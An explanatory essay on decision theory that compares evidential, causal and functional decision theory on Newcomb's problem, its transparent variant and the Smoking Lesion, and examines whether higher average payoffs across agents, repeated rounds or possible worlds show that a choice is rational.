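# Judging decision theories by their average payoff, in repeated play and across possible worlds

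## What are the rival theories, and on which problems do they disagree?

A decision theory is a rule for picking the rational option, given what an agent believes and values. The main rival theories recommend the same option in most everyday choices. They disagree about certain thought experiments, most of them based on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice is evidence of something it cannot cause. Philosophers have argued over these cases since 1969 without agreeing. Some propose that the better theory is the one whose followers end up with more money on average. This proposal is ambiguous, because the average can be taken over many agents, many rounds or many possible worlds.

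### Credence, utility and expected utility

Decision theorists describe an agent with two sets of numbers. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so an agent who is 90% confident of rain has a credence of 0.9 in rain. A utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to derive utilities from preferences, using three holidays as an example. Suppose that you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and that Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. If you would be equally happy with Bangkok for certain or with a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

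The endpoints are arbitrary, and utilities built this way cannot be compared between people, which is a problem when averaging over several agents. The usual remedy is to use sums of money and assume that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Under all the rival theories, agents should maximize expected utility, but the theories differ on which probabilities to use as weights.

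The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will have more fun by not studying, whether she is going to pass (utility 5 against 1) or fail (−2 against −8), so she doesn't study. But she overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't, so studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

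There are two ways to repair her reasoning. Evidential decision theory (EDT) keeps her columns, "pass" and "fail", and weights each by its probability given the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the columns, because her act can influence whether she passes. The new columns are states, which are ways the world may be that the present act cannot influence. Here a state specifies how the result depends on studying: she would pass either way (credence 0.2, say), pass only if she studied (0.7), or fail either way (0.1). The expected utilities again come to 0.1 and −0.6.

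Let S₁ to Sₙ be the states, and let u(A, S) be the utility of doing act A in state S. The two formulas are then:

> EDT: V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × u(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × u(A, Sₙ)
>
> CDT: U(A) = P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × u(A, Sₙ)

P(S | A) is the probability of S given A, roughly the credence the agent would have in S on learning that she does A. A follower of EDT therefore counts each act as evidence about the world and chooses the one that would lead her to expect the best outcome. A follower of CDT holds fixed whatever her act cannot influence and chooses the act with the best expected effects. The causal formula here is the one the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it alongside several other versions, which give the same advice when a case meets their background assumptions.

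If the act provides no evidence about the state, P(S | A) equals P(S) and the two formulas give the same number. They can disagree only if the act is evidence about a state it cannot influence.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented a case of this kind, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed what she will do, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it guessed she would take only that box. The agent knows all of this.

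| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asked only that the agent have enormous confidence in the predictor. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, put a figure on it, 90%, which makes the evidential calculation easy to follow:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
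- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. CDT recommends two-boxing, and its recommendation doesn't depend on the 90% figure. Let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Her choice can't change the contents, so p is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state.

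Nozick also illustrated this with an example, which the textbook chapter retells. A friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to get as much money as possible. She will advise you to take both boxes, whether the opaque one is empty or full. You know her advice before she gives it, so it is odd to act against it merely because she is absent.

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Let r be the predictor's reliability, the probability that it foresaw an act given that the agent performs it, and suppose r is the same for both acts. By EDT's calculation, one-boxing is worth r × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − r × $1,000,000. The two are equal when r = 0.5005, and above that figure EDT recommends one-boxing. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners'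 Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the general rule that EDT and CDT disagree if and only if the average of the predictor's reliability for one-boxers and its reliability for two-boxers exceeds (1 + q)/2, where q is the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

EDT uses the probability of a forecast given an act, but Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with the observation that "right 90% of the time" can instead refer to the probability of an act given a forecast. Suppose that nine people in ten one-box, and that a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. Nine in ten of its forecasts come true, but it is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so its average accuracy across the two acts is 0.5. Because its forecasts don't vary with the acts, EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

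Lewis's main purpose was to show that the puzzle does not need a predictor with uncanny powers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two separated partners each choose whether to confess. If one partner thinks much as the other does, her choice is evidence about the other's, and the other fills the predictor's role. In the textbook chapter's version, each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight years. An agent who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does expects to serve four years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent, so EDT recommends silence. CDT recommends confessing because it shortens her sentence whatever her partner does, even though both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

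Opinion remains split. Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third rule, FDT, in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. A good predictor has in effect already worked through her reasoning, much as two calculators far apart can work through the same sum. So when she considers taking both boxes, she also supposes that the predictor probably foresaw it.

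In Newcomb's problem her figures match the evidential ones, $900,000 and $101,000, and she takes one box, but for a different reason. She counts only the correlations between her act and the world that run through her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for working out which facts depend on a procedure in this way, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

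### When the agent can see the money

Both boxes are transparent in a variant of the problem. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees the million, should she take both boxes?

CDT recommends taking both boxes, for the same reason as before, and EDT now agrees. Once the agent can see the million, her act is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so the evidential values are $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one. Schmidtz and Wright report similar inclinations. They would take one box if all they knew for sure was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers roughly $100,000. They would take both if the opaque box became transparent, because average payoffs would then no longer be relevant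 to them.

FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even here. The agent reasons that if her decision procedure produces "take both" when she sees a full box, the predictor probably foresaw this and left the box empty.

*Updateless* choice gives the same answer. An updateless agent chooses among policies, which are plans that assign an act to every observation she might make. She picks the policy that was best by her beliefs before she saw anything (*ex ante*) and follows it whatever she observes, instead of choosing the act that is best given what she has seen.

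If the predictor is 90% reliable about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, an agent who follows the policy "take one box if it is full, both if it is empty" finds the million nine times in ten and otherwise collects $1,000. That policy is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100 on average, while "always take both" is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Updateless choice and FDT overlap heavily, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT chooses among policies.

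### The Smoking Lesion

CDT leaves its followers with less in the cases so far, but the Smoking Lesion is the standard example in its favor. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, so smokers get cancer more often than others. The agent doesn't know whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000.

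This is Newcomb's payoff table with different labels. Smoking corresponds to taking both boxes, and avoiding cancer corresponds to finding the million. If nine in ten smokers and one in ten abstainers get cancer, the simple evidential calculation gives $900,000 for abstaining and $101,000 for smoking, so EDT recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking because the agent either has the lesion or doesn't, and smoking is worth an extra $1,000 either way. Many people who hesitate over Newcomb's problem find CDT's answer obvious here. Lewis had such cases in mind when he accused the noncausal theory of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

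Like CDT, FDT recommends smoking in this case. The lesion, unlike a predictor, doesn't model the agent's reasoning, so she has no reason to think her chance of cancer would differ if her decision procedure had a different output. An updateless agent who evaluates policies in FDT's way also smokes. Being updateless makes no difference here because there is no observation to set aside.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, box full | Smoking Lesion |
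|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Abstain |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
| FDT | One box | One box | Smoke |

Any two of the theories agree on exactly one of these problems. However, the entry for EDT in the last column is disputed. In the "tickle defence", defenders of EDT argue that the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, and that an agent who notices the desire already has all the evidence her act could give her. Smoking is then no further sign of cancer, so EDT permits it. Yudkowsky and Soares also criticize the example, pointing out that in a population of EDT followers nobody would smoke, so the correlation that the story needs could not arise among them.

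### Three kinds of average

Somebody who claims that one-boxers do better on average may have any of three comparisons in mind.

One way to average payoffs is over many agents. Suppose 1,000 people one-box and 1,000 others two-box, each playing once against a predictor who is 90% reliable. About 900 of the one-boxers get $1 million and about 900 of the two-boxers get $1,000, so the group means are close to $900,000 and $101,000. One-boxers rely on this comparison in the taunt that Lewis reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich*. It compares different people, and the one-boxers may have faced quite different boxes from the two-boxers.

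Another option is to average over one agent's repeated plays. Leslie (1991) imagined having faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could whether to open both. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly define their measure as the utility they would expect agents to attain on average "if they face the dilemma repeatedly". In repeated play, the person stays the same while the acts can vary. But a choice made in an early round could also affect what the predictor expects in a later one, which can't happen in the single case.

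The remaining average is over possible worlds, each weighted by how probable it was before the agent observed anything. In the original Newcomb's problem it yields the same $900,000 and $101,000, so it is easily mistaken for an average over agents or rounds. In the transparent version, this average and the payoff in the agent's actual situation favor different choices. The policy of leaving the $1,000 when the other box is full averages $900,100 across all the worlds the agent might have been in, against $101,000 for always taking both boxes. But an agent who sees the full box and leaves the $1,000 gets $1,000 less than she could have in the world she knows she is in.

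## Does a higher average payoff show that a choice is rational?

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers average about $900,000 and two-boxers about $101,000. Evidentialists, who defend EDT, often take this gap as proof that two-boxing is irrational. Causalists, who defend CDT, accept the figures but reject the conclusion, because most two-boxers never had a million dollars in front of them. The two sides therefore disagree about whose winnings it is fair to compare. Each has a standard of fairness that favors its own theory, and neither has found a reason for its standard that the other must accept.

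### The argument in four steps

The argument takes its name from the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Arif Ahmed and Huw Price set it out in 2012, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, repeats their version with slight changes. In substance it runs:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that step 1 is true.
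3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT recommends the foreseeably worse option to anyone who faces Newcomb's problem.

Step 1 needs no experiment because it follows from the description of the problem, as Wells (2019) points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. Causalists accept step 2 as well. In *Why Ain'cha Rich*, Lewis wrote that he and his fellow two-boxers knew what to expect.

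None of the four steps is about rationality. Ahmed and Price add that if everyone knows that a strategy does better on average, it is rational to follow it, even if it is irrational according to CDT. The argument depends on this further step, and it is the one Weatherson rejects. The word "worse" in step 4 makes the further step seem smaller than it is. Two-boxing is worse in the sense that people who do it end up poorer on average, but it doesn't follow that any of them would have been richer if they had taken one box.

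An evidentialist could try to connect average payoff to rationality with the general principle that a choice is rational if and only if it maximizes expected return. Wells objects that an act's expected return is the same thing as its evidential expected utility. The figures of $900,000 and $101,000 come from EDT's own formula, so a causalist who accepted the principle would already have given up CDT. He therefore recasts the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which reasons from a fact to whatever best accounts for it. EDT's followers are richer than CDT's in Newcomb's problem, and the proposed explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT doesn't.

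### The money was there beforehand

Causalists explain the higher payoff differently. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) concluded that if a good predictor rewards people for their predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" one-boxers, because the million is either in the box or not before they choose, so their choice doesn't cause the reward.

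The force of this reply is easier to see if the earlier example of 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers is split up by what was in the opaque box:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 900 people get $1,000,000 | 100 people get $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | 100 people get $0 | 900 people get $1,000 |
| Average | $900,000 | $101,000 |

In each of the first two rows, the two-boxers do better by $1,000. The one-boxers have the higher average only because far more of them faced a full box. Those extra full boxes add $800,000 to their average, and the $1,000 that each one-boxer leaves behind reduces the gap to $799,000.

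Wells illustrates the reply with two agents who face the boxes once a month for many months. Eva always takes one box and Casey always takes both. To keep the rounds separate, he stipulates that each time, both agents believe the decision is a one-off and remember nothing of earlier rounds. In most months Eva makes $1,000,000 and Casey makes $1,000.

Wells compares Eva and Casey with the players of a game he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer looks at each player the day before and puts $1 million in the opaque box if he judges that she has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue gets rich as fast as Eva does, but nobody would infer that she chooses well. She gives up $1,000 a month by leaving the other box, and she is rich because of her eyes. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a brain scan, and foresees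 one-boxing in anyone with a certain neural property, then on Wells's account Eva is richer than Casey because she has that property, just as Blue is richer than Green because of her eyes.

Wells accepts that wealth can sometimes reflect good choices. In another of his games, a fair coin determines whether a box holds a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and the player may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A player who always takes it for free gains $1,000 a month on average, while one who always pays loses $2,000. The coin gives both players the same chances, so only their choices can explain the difference. Wells then builds a similar game in which he thinks EDT's followers end up poorer than CDT's, but Ahmed (2020) disputes this in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*.

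Causalists can admit that it pays to be the kind of person who one-boxes. Weirich (2015), in a review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, reports that they commonly concede that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem may rationally turn herself into a one-boxer before the prediction, if she can. Doing so would influence what goes into the box. After the prediction, her choice only affects whether she gets the extra $1,000.

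The comparison with Bluecomb has a weakness, however. Blue knows the color of her eyes, so her choice gives her no new evidence about the box, and Wells acknowledges that EDT would recommend taking both. Eva doesn't know the result of her brain scan, and her choice is evidence about it. An evidentialist can therefore agree that Blue's wealth doesn't show that her choice was rational and still maintain that Eva's does.

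### Did the two-boxers lack an opportunity?

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) calls the causalist reply the "opportunity defence" and questions whether two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. His argument starts from a type of thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised for the debate about free will.

Jones is about to vote for either Obama or McCain. Black has secretly put a chip in his brain. It detects a pattern of activity that always appears a few seconds before Jones decides to vote for McCain. If the pattern appears, Black will intervene and make Jones choose Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama on his own. Those who use such examples typically conclude that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain, although nobody interfered with him.

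Ahmed then replaces the votes with money. One button, O, pays $1,000 and the other, M, pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that always precedes a decision to press M, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1 million. Jones knows all this. By the time Jones chooses, Black either has or hasn't reprogrammed the machine, so Jones faces a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. The pattern never appears, and Jones presses O for $1,000.

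Nothing stopped Jones from pressing M. If Black's plan deprived the voter of any opportunity to vote for McCain, then by the same reasoning it deprives Jones of any opportunity to press M without making a million. Someone who can press M, and can't press it without making a million, can make a million. So Jones had an opportunity to make a million, and he can't excuse his poverty by saying that he didn't.

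A causalist can answer that Jones's opportunities depend on what would have happened if he had chosen differently and the past had stayed the same. The chip had detected nothing, so pressing M would have earned him nothing. Ahmed concedes that the opportunity defence survives in this sense of "opportunity". But in this sense the voter did have an opportunity to vote for McCain, because the chip had detected nothing in his case either. Ahmed therefore concludes only that nobody can consistently claim that both the voter and the two-boxer lacked an opportunity.

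CDT doesn't require the claim about the voter, so causalists can give up that claim to avoid the problem. But they then have to understand opportunities by holding fixed whatever the act can't cause, which is how CDT already evaluates acts.

Ahmed also doubts that lacking an opportunity in the causalist's sense is always a good excuse. He cites a case by the philosopher William MacAskill in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks that someone who takes both boxes can reasonably be blamed for gambling with the children's lives. Many people may share this reaction, but it is weak evidence about the original problem. Gum is worth so little that one-boxers seem to lose nothing by leaving it, whereas causalists object to one-boxing because it gives up something of value.

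### When do two people face the same choice?

In his 2014 book, Ahmed also replies to the causalists more directly. Schwarz (2021), in a blog post on its seventh chapter, reports that Ahmed agrees with them that the agent would get more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque one holds, but thinks that this "looks beside the point". Ahmed cares about whether the people whose winnings we compare faced the same choice.

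Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* is a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Erica defends Ahmed's criterion that two people face the same choice if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Eva and Casey seem to meet this condition. They have the same two options, know the same things about the predictor, and both want money. Their boxes usually have different contents, but neither can see inside.

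The criterion rules out many comparisons that clearly prove nothing. Blue and Green, for example, have different evidence, because each knows her own eye color. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The supporters of CDT eat better, but the two groups had different options.

Ahmed's criterion also fits the idea that rationality depends on what an agent believes and wants. If two people have the same beliefs and desires, a fact hidden from both shouldn't make an act rational for one and irrational for the other. But causalists can accept this, since under CDT the same acts are rational for both people. They only deny that if the two choose differently, the richer one must have chosen better. The hidden fact may explain why one is richer without affecting what either should have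 done.

It is also debatable whether Eva and Casey have the same beliefs. Weatherson observes that in Newcomb's problem a follower of CDT thinks the opaque box is empty, while a follower of EDT thinks it is full. Suppose that each woman is sure what she will do and that the predictor is 90% reliable. Eva's credence that the box contains the million is then 0.9, and Casey's is 0.1. They share their conditional credences, such as the probability of the million given one-boxing. An evidentialist could say that only these need to match, but these are the credences EDT uses to evaluate acts, whereas CDT uses the unconditional credences on which Eva and Casey differ.

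### Fred and the transparent boxes

Causalists have a counterargument, which Gallow credits to Gibbard and Harper. In the dialogue, Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Erica and Chloe each saw that there was no million for them. Fred saw a million in his box and took only that box, leaving the $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that this was a mistake. But Fred went home richer than Erica, so if her winnings show that she was rational in Newcomb's problem, his should show that he was rational in this game.

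With a 90% reliable predictor, people who would leave the $1,000, like Fred, average almost nine times as much as people who always take both boxes, so Fred's result wasn't just luck. Followers of EDT always take both boxes here, so people like Fred can challenge them with the question "Why aren't you rich?"

Ahmed's criterion gives Erica a consistent answer. Fred knew that his box held a million and she knew that hers was empty, so they had different evidence and didn't face the same choice. The comparison should be among people who see the same thing. Among them, EDT's followers end up $1,000 richer than people who leave the $1,000 behind, whether the box is full or empty. According to Schwarz, Ahmed says that if an agent sees that there is no million, getting a million is not a foreseeable result of anything she might do.

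This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the evidentialists' excuse look much like the causalists'. EDT's followers say they are poor in the transparent game because there was no million in front of them, and Casey says the same in Newcomb's problem. Unlike Casey, they could see that the box was empty. So evidentialists need to explain why an empty box excuses a poor result only if the agent knows it is empty.

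Schwarz doubts that they can do so without assuming EDT. In his view, Ahmed judges decision rules by the payoff that an agent should expect at the time of choice, using the probability of each outcome given each act. This amounts to judging them by whether they agree with EDT. Schwarz himself would compare only people for whom everything relevant outside their control is the same, including the contents of the boxes. Supporters of FDT group people more broadly than either of them, and count those who see a full box and those who see an empty one as facing the same problem. Each way of grouping people favors a different theory:

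| Who faces the same choice? | Richer in Newcomb's problem | Richer in the transparent version | Theory favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same options, beliefs and values | One-boxers | Those who take both boxes | EDT |
| People whose boxes have the same contents | Two-boxers | Those who take both boxes | CDT |
| Everyone in the game, whatever they see | One-boxers | Those who would leave the $1,000 beside a full box | FDT |

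Ahmed complains in a footnote that causalists have no justification for their grouping that doesn't beg the question. Schwarz agrees, but replies that neither Ahmed nor the supporters of FDT have one for their own groupings.

### A standoff

Lewis had already called the dispute a standoff in 1981, for a different reason. He asked whether evidentialists must at least admit that a predictor *could* make irrational people rich. So he imagined the predictor announcing that he would now leave a million for anyone he expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational.

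He found that no such game is possible. If EDT calls one-boxing irrational, the predictor leaves the million for one-boxers. One-boxing is then strong evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it after all. The same thing happens if EDT calls two-boxing irrational. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, the predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and EDT doesn't rank them equally after all. An evidentialist can therefore consistently deny that anyone could predictably get rich by choosing irrationally in this way, while causalists can just as consistently maintain that it happens in every round of Newcomb's problem.

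The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2018 that the deadlock comes from an ambiguity in the idea of a fair comparison. He proposed a condition that both sides could accept: people's payoffs reflect the rationality of their decisions only if their circumstances are the same, apart from those decisions and whatever the decisions make a difference to.

His own example involves two buttons, marked "black" and "blonde". Each person knows their hair color and presses one button. Pressing the matching button pays $1,000,000 to people with black hair and $100 to people with blonde hair, and pressing the other button pays nothing. If the two groups are the same size and 99% of each press the matching button, those who press "black" average $990,000 and those who press "blonde" average $99. The comparison is unfair because pressing a button doesn't change anyone's hair color.

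Whether it is fair to compare one-boxers with two-boxers depends on what "making a difference" means. If it means causing something, the choice makes no difference to the contents of the opaque box, so one-boxers and two-boxers were in different circumstances and the comparison is unfair. If it means providing evidence of something, the choice does make a difference, and the comparison is fair. But CDT and EDT disagree about whether rational agents should care about causes or about evidence, so an evidentialist has to reject the causal meaning, and with it CDT, before the argument can start.

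The same diagnosis applies to Wells's argument about Eva and Casey. He counts the contents of the box as part of an agent's circumstances because the agent can't causally influence them. A causalist can therefore explain Eva's wealth without admitting that she chose well, but the argument gives an evidentialist no reason to prefer that explanation.

Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden tried to break the deadlock in 2016 with a different game. A perfect predictor fills three crates, A, B and C, and the agent may take one of them. People who take A get $1,000,000. People who take C get nothing, because the predictor leaves every crate empty if it foresees that choice. Hare and Hedden argue that a follower of CDT will nevertheless take C:

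- If the predictor foresaw A, crate B holds more than crate A. Otherwise the two hold the same amount. She therefore rules out taking A.
- Since she is sure she won't take A, she is also sure that the predictor didn't foresee it. If it foresaw B, crate C holds more than crate B, and if it foresaw C, both are empty. She therefore rules out taking B.

In Newcomb's problem, causalists can say that two-boxers got $1,000 more than they would have got by one-boxing. They can't say anything similar here, because the people who took C faced only empty crates and would have done equally well with A or B. Hare and Hedden concluded that this game, unlike Newcomb's, doesn't end in a stalemate. Bales replied that a tie is enough for the causalist. To show that C is a worse choice than A, an evidentialist still has to compare people with empty crates to people with full ones, which causalists reject as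 unfair. But a tie doesn't give anyone a reason to take C either.

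## What does playing a problem many times show about playing it once?

A single round of Newcomb's problem proves little about either choice, because some two-boxers get lucky. In Gallow's dialogue, a two-boxer named Chris finds the million and goes home richer than Erica, who took one box. Erica replies that she cares about each choice's average payoff over many rounds. Repetition averages out luck, but it only shows which payoffs usually accompany an act. Evidentialists and causalists can agree on those payoffs and still disagree about what to do. In some repeated games, however, they also agree about what to do, because the causalist has her own reason to take one box.

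### The law of large numbers

Erica relies on the weak law of large numbers. Suppose the rounds are independent and an act has the same expected payoff in each. As the number of rounds grows, the probability that the average payoff falls within any given margin of the expected payoff, however small, approaches 1.

With a 90% reliable predictor, the standard deviation of one round's payoff (a measure of its spread) is $300,000 for either act. The average over n rounds has a standard deviation of $300,000/√n, which is $30,000 after 100 rounds and $3,000 after 10,000. If a one-boxer and a two-boxer each play a single round, the two-boxer has a 19% chance of ending up richer. Over 100 rounds that chance is practically zero, because the expected averages are $799,000 apart.

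Erica concludes that two-boxing is irrational even once. If an act is rational once, she argues, it is rational every time the agent faces the same choice, and nobody should choose to be poorer in the long run. But a long run can only tell us about a single choice in this way if it meets three conditions:

- The problem is the same in every round, including the options, the payoffs and what the agent believes.
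- The rounds are independent, so a correct forecast in one doesn't make a correct forecast in another more likely.
- The choice in one round has no influence on later predictions.

If the problem changes between rounds, the average mixes the results of different decisions. Someone who plays the transparent version a hundred times may see a full box in some rounds and an empty one in others, and Erica counts these as different choices.

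If the rounds aren't independent, repetition may not remove any of the luck. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain once, before the first round, and uses that scan to fill the boxes in every round. The scan has a 90% chance of being right. Someone who always takes one box then averages either $1,000,000 or nothing, however many rounds she plays. Her expected average is $900,000, but playing more rounds doesn't bring her actual average any closer to it.

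Even a long run that meets all three conditions does not undermine the causalist's argument. As Gallow's two-boxer Chloe points out, if her choices have no influence on later predictions, the predictor could make all its predictions before the first round. Over a hundred rounds, every opaque box would then be filled or left empty before she first chose. Whatever the boxes contain, taking both every time yields $100,000 more than taking one every time. As in the single case, Erica's long run is worth more than Chloe's (by about $80 million) only because more of her boxes are full. The law of large numbers makes the two averages nearly certain, but both sides already accepted those averages.

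### When the predictor copies the last choice

Now suppose each choice affects the next prediction, because the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the agent took one box in the previous round. Taking both boxes gains her $1,000 now and costs her $1,000,000 next round. That loss is an ordinary effect of her act, so CDT takes it into account.

If there are ten rounds and the first opaque box is empty, the totals are:

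| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Both boxes every time | $10,000 |
| One box every time | $9,000,000 |
| One box nine times, then both | $9,001,000 |

CDT recommends one-boxing in the first nine rounds and two-boxing in the tenth. In the tenth round, the agent's choice can't affect a later box, so she takes the extra $1,000. Planning to do this doesn't undermine her reason for one-boxing in round nine, because what is in the tenth box depends only on her choice in round nine. EDT recommends the same plan, because an agent who remembers her last choice already knows what is in the opaque box, so her present choice is no evidence about it.

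The copying doesn't have to be perfect. If the predictor copies her last choice correctly with probability r, one-boxing raises the chance of a million in the next round from 1 − r to r. This increase is worth more than $1,000 whenever r exceeds 0.5005, which is also the threshold above which EDT recommends one-boxing in a single round. The thresholds match because her choice is correlated with the next box in repeated play as strongly as it is with the present box in a single round, but in repeated play the correlation is causal. Impatience hardly matters either. With perfect copying, a follower of CDT would take both boxes before the last round only if she valued a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent now.

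Followers of CDT also one-box in this game, so the fact that one-boxers get rich in it is no objection to CDT. Chloe says she would one-box too if her choices influenced later predictions, and that she would learn nothing interesting from such a game about a choice she will make only once. Erica agrees. So a report that one-boxing wins in repeated play is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether the predictor uses the player's past choices.

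### Average wealth and typical growth

In these games, the payoffs add up from round to round. When payoffs multiply instead, "doing better on average" is ambiguous even without a predictor.

Suppose a player stakes all her wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to it and tails removes 40%. The mean factor per toss is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, so average wealth across a large population of such players grows by 5% per toss. But a player who gets one head and one tail multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical growth factor is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, so she loses about 5% per toss.

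If you start with $1,000, two tosses leave you with $2,250, $900, $900 or $360, all equally likely. The mean is $1,102.50, although three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 tosses, a few enormous fortunes bring the mean to over $131,000, while the median player has about $5 and only about 14% of players are ahead.

This is consistent with the law of large numbers, which concerns sums. The factors multiply, but their logarithms add, so the average logarithm approaches a value that corresponds to a 5% loss per toss. If you staked a fixed $1,000 every time, borrowing when necessary, the payoffs would add and your average gain would approach $50 per toss.

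EDT and CDT give the same advice about this bet, because staking money is no evidence about how a fair coin will land. Someone who values money linearly should accept it every time, and someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth should refuse. Staking a quarter of one's wealth on each toss gives the best long-run growth, typically a factor of about 1.006 per toss. So the advice to maximize the average payoff doesn't determine how much to bet until someone specifies which average. The prizes in Newcomb's problem are fixed sums, so the average over many players equals the average over many independent rounds.

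Even when payoffs add up, a good result over many bets may not justify taking a single one. The economist Paul Samuelson made this objection in 1963. He had offered a colleague a coin-toss bet that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets. This seems sensible, since the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than one chance in 2,000 of an overall loss.

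Samuelson proved that no one who maximizes expected utility can consistently give both answers if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might lead to. After 99 bets, the colleague would refuse another however much he then had, so he would prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he would prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The colleague mistakenly focused on the average gain per bet, which becomes more predictable as the number of bets grows. His wealth depends on the total gain, whose standard deviation increases from $150 for one bet to $1,500 for a hundred, while the largest possible loss increases from $100 to $10,000. The proof assumes that he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth. If he would accept it once he was a few thousand dollars richer, his answers could be consistent.

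This is a problem for Erica's use of the long run. If money has linear value, a single bet is worth taking for its expected gain of $50, and repetition doesn't strengthen the case for it. If it doesn't, a favorable average over many bets can't show that one bet is worth taking. The same goes for Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist who values money linearly prefers an expected $900,000 to an expected $101,000 in a single round, and a causalist who rejects that calculation for one round has no reason to accept it for a hundred.

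### What do learners settle on?

Another way to use repetition is to let an agent learn from experience, without giving it a decision theory. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has criticized decision theorists for assuming that an agent already has a model of the world and asking only how it should choose. In her view, learning a model and choosing an action can't be separated, because realistic agents have to learn everything they know, including how the predictor behaves.

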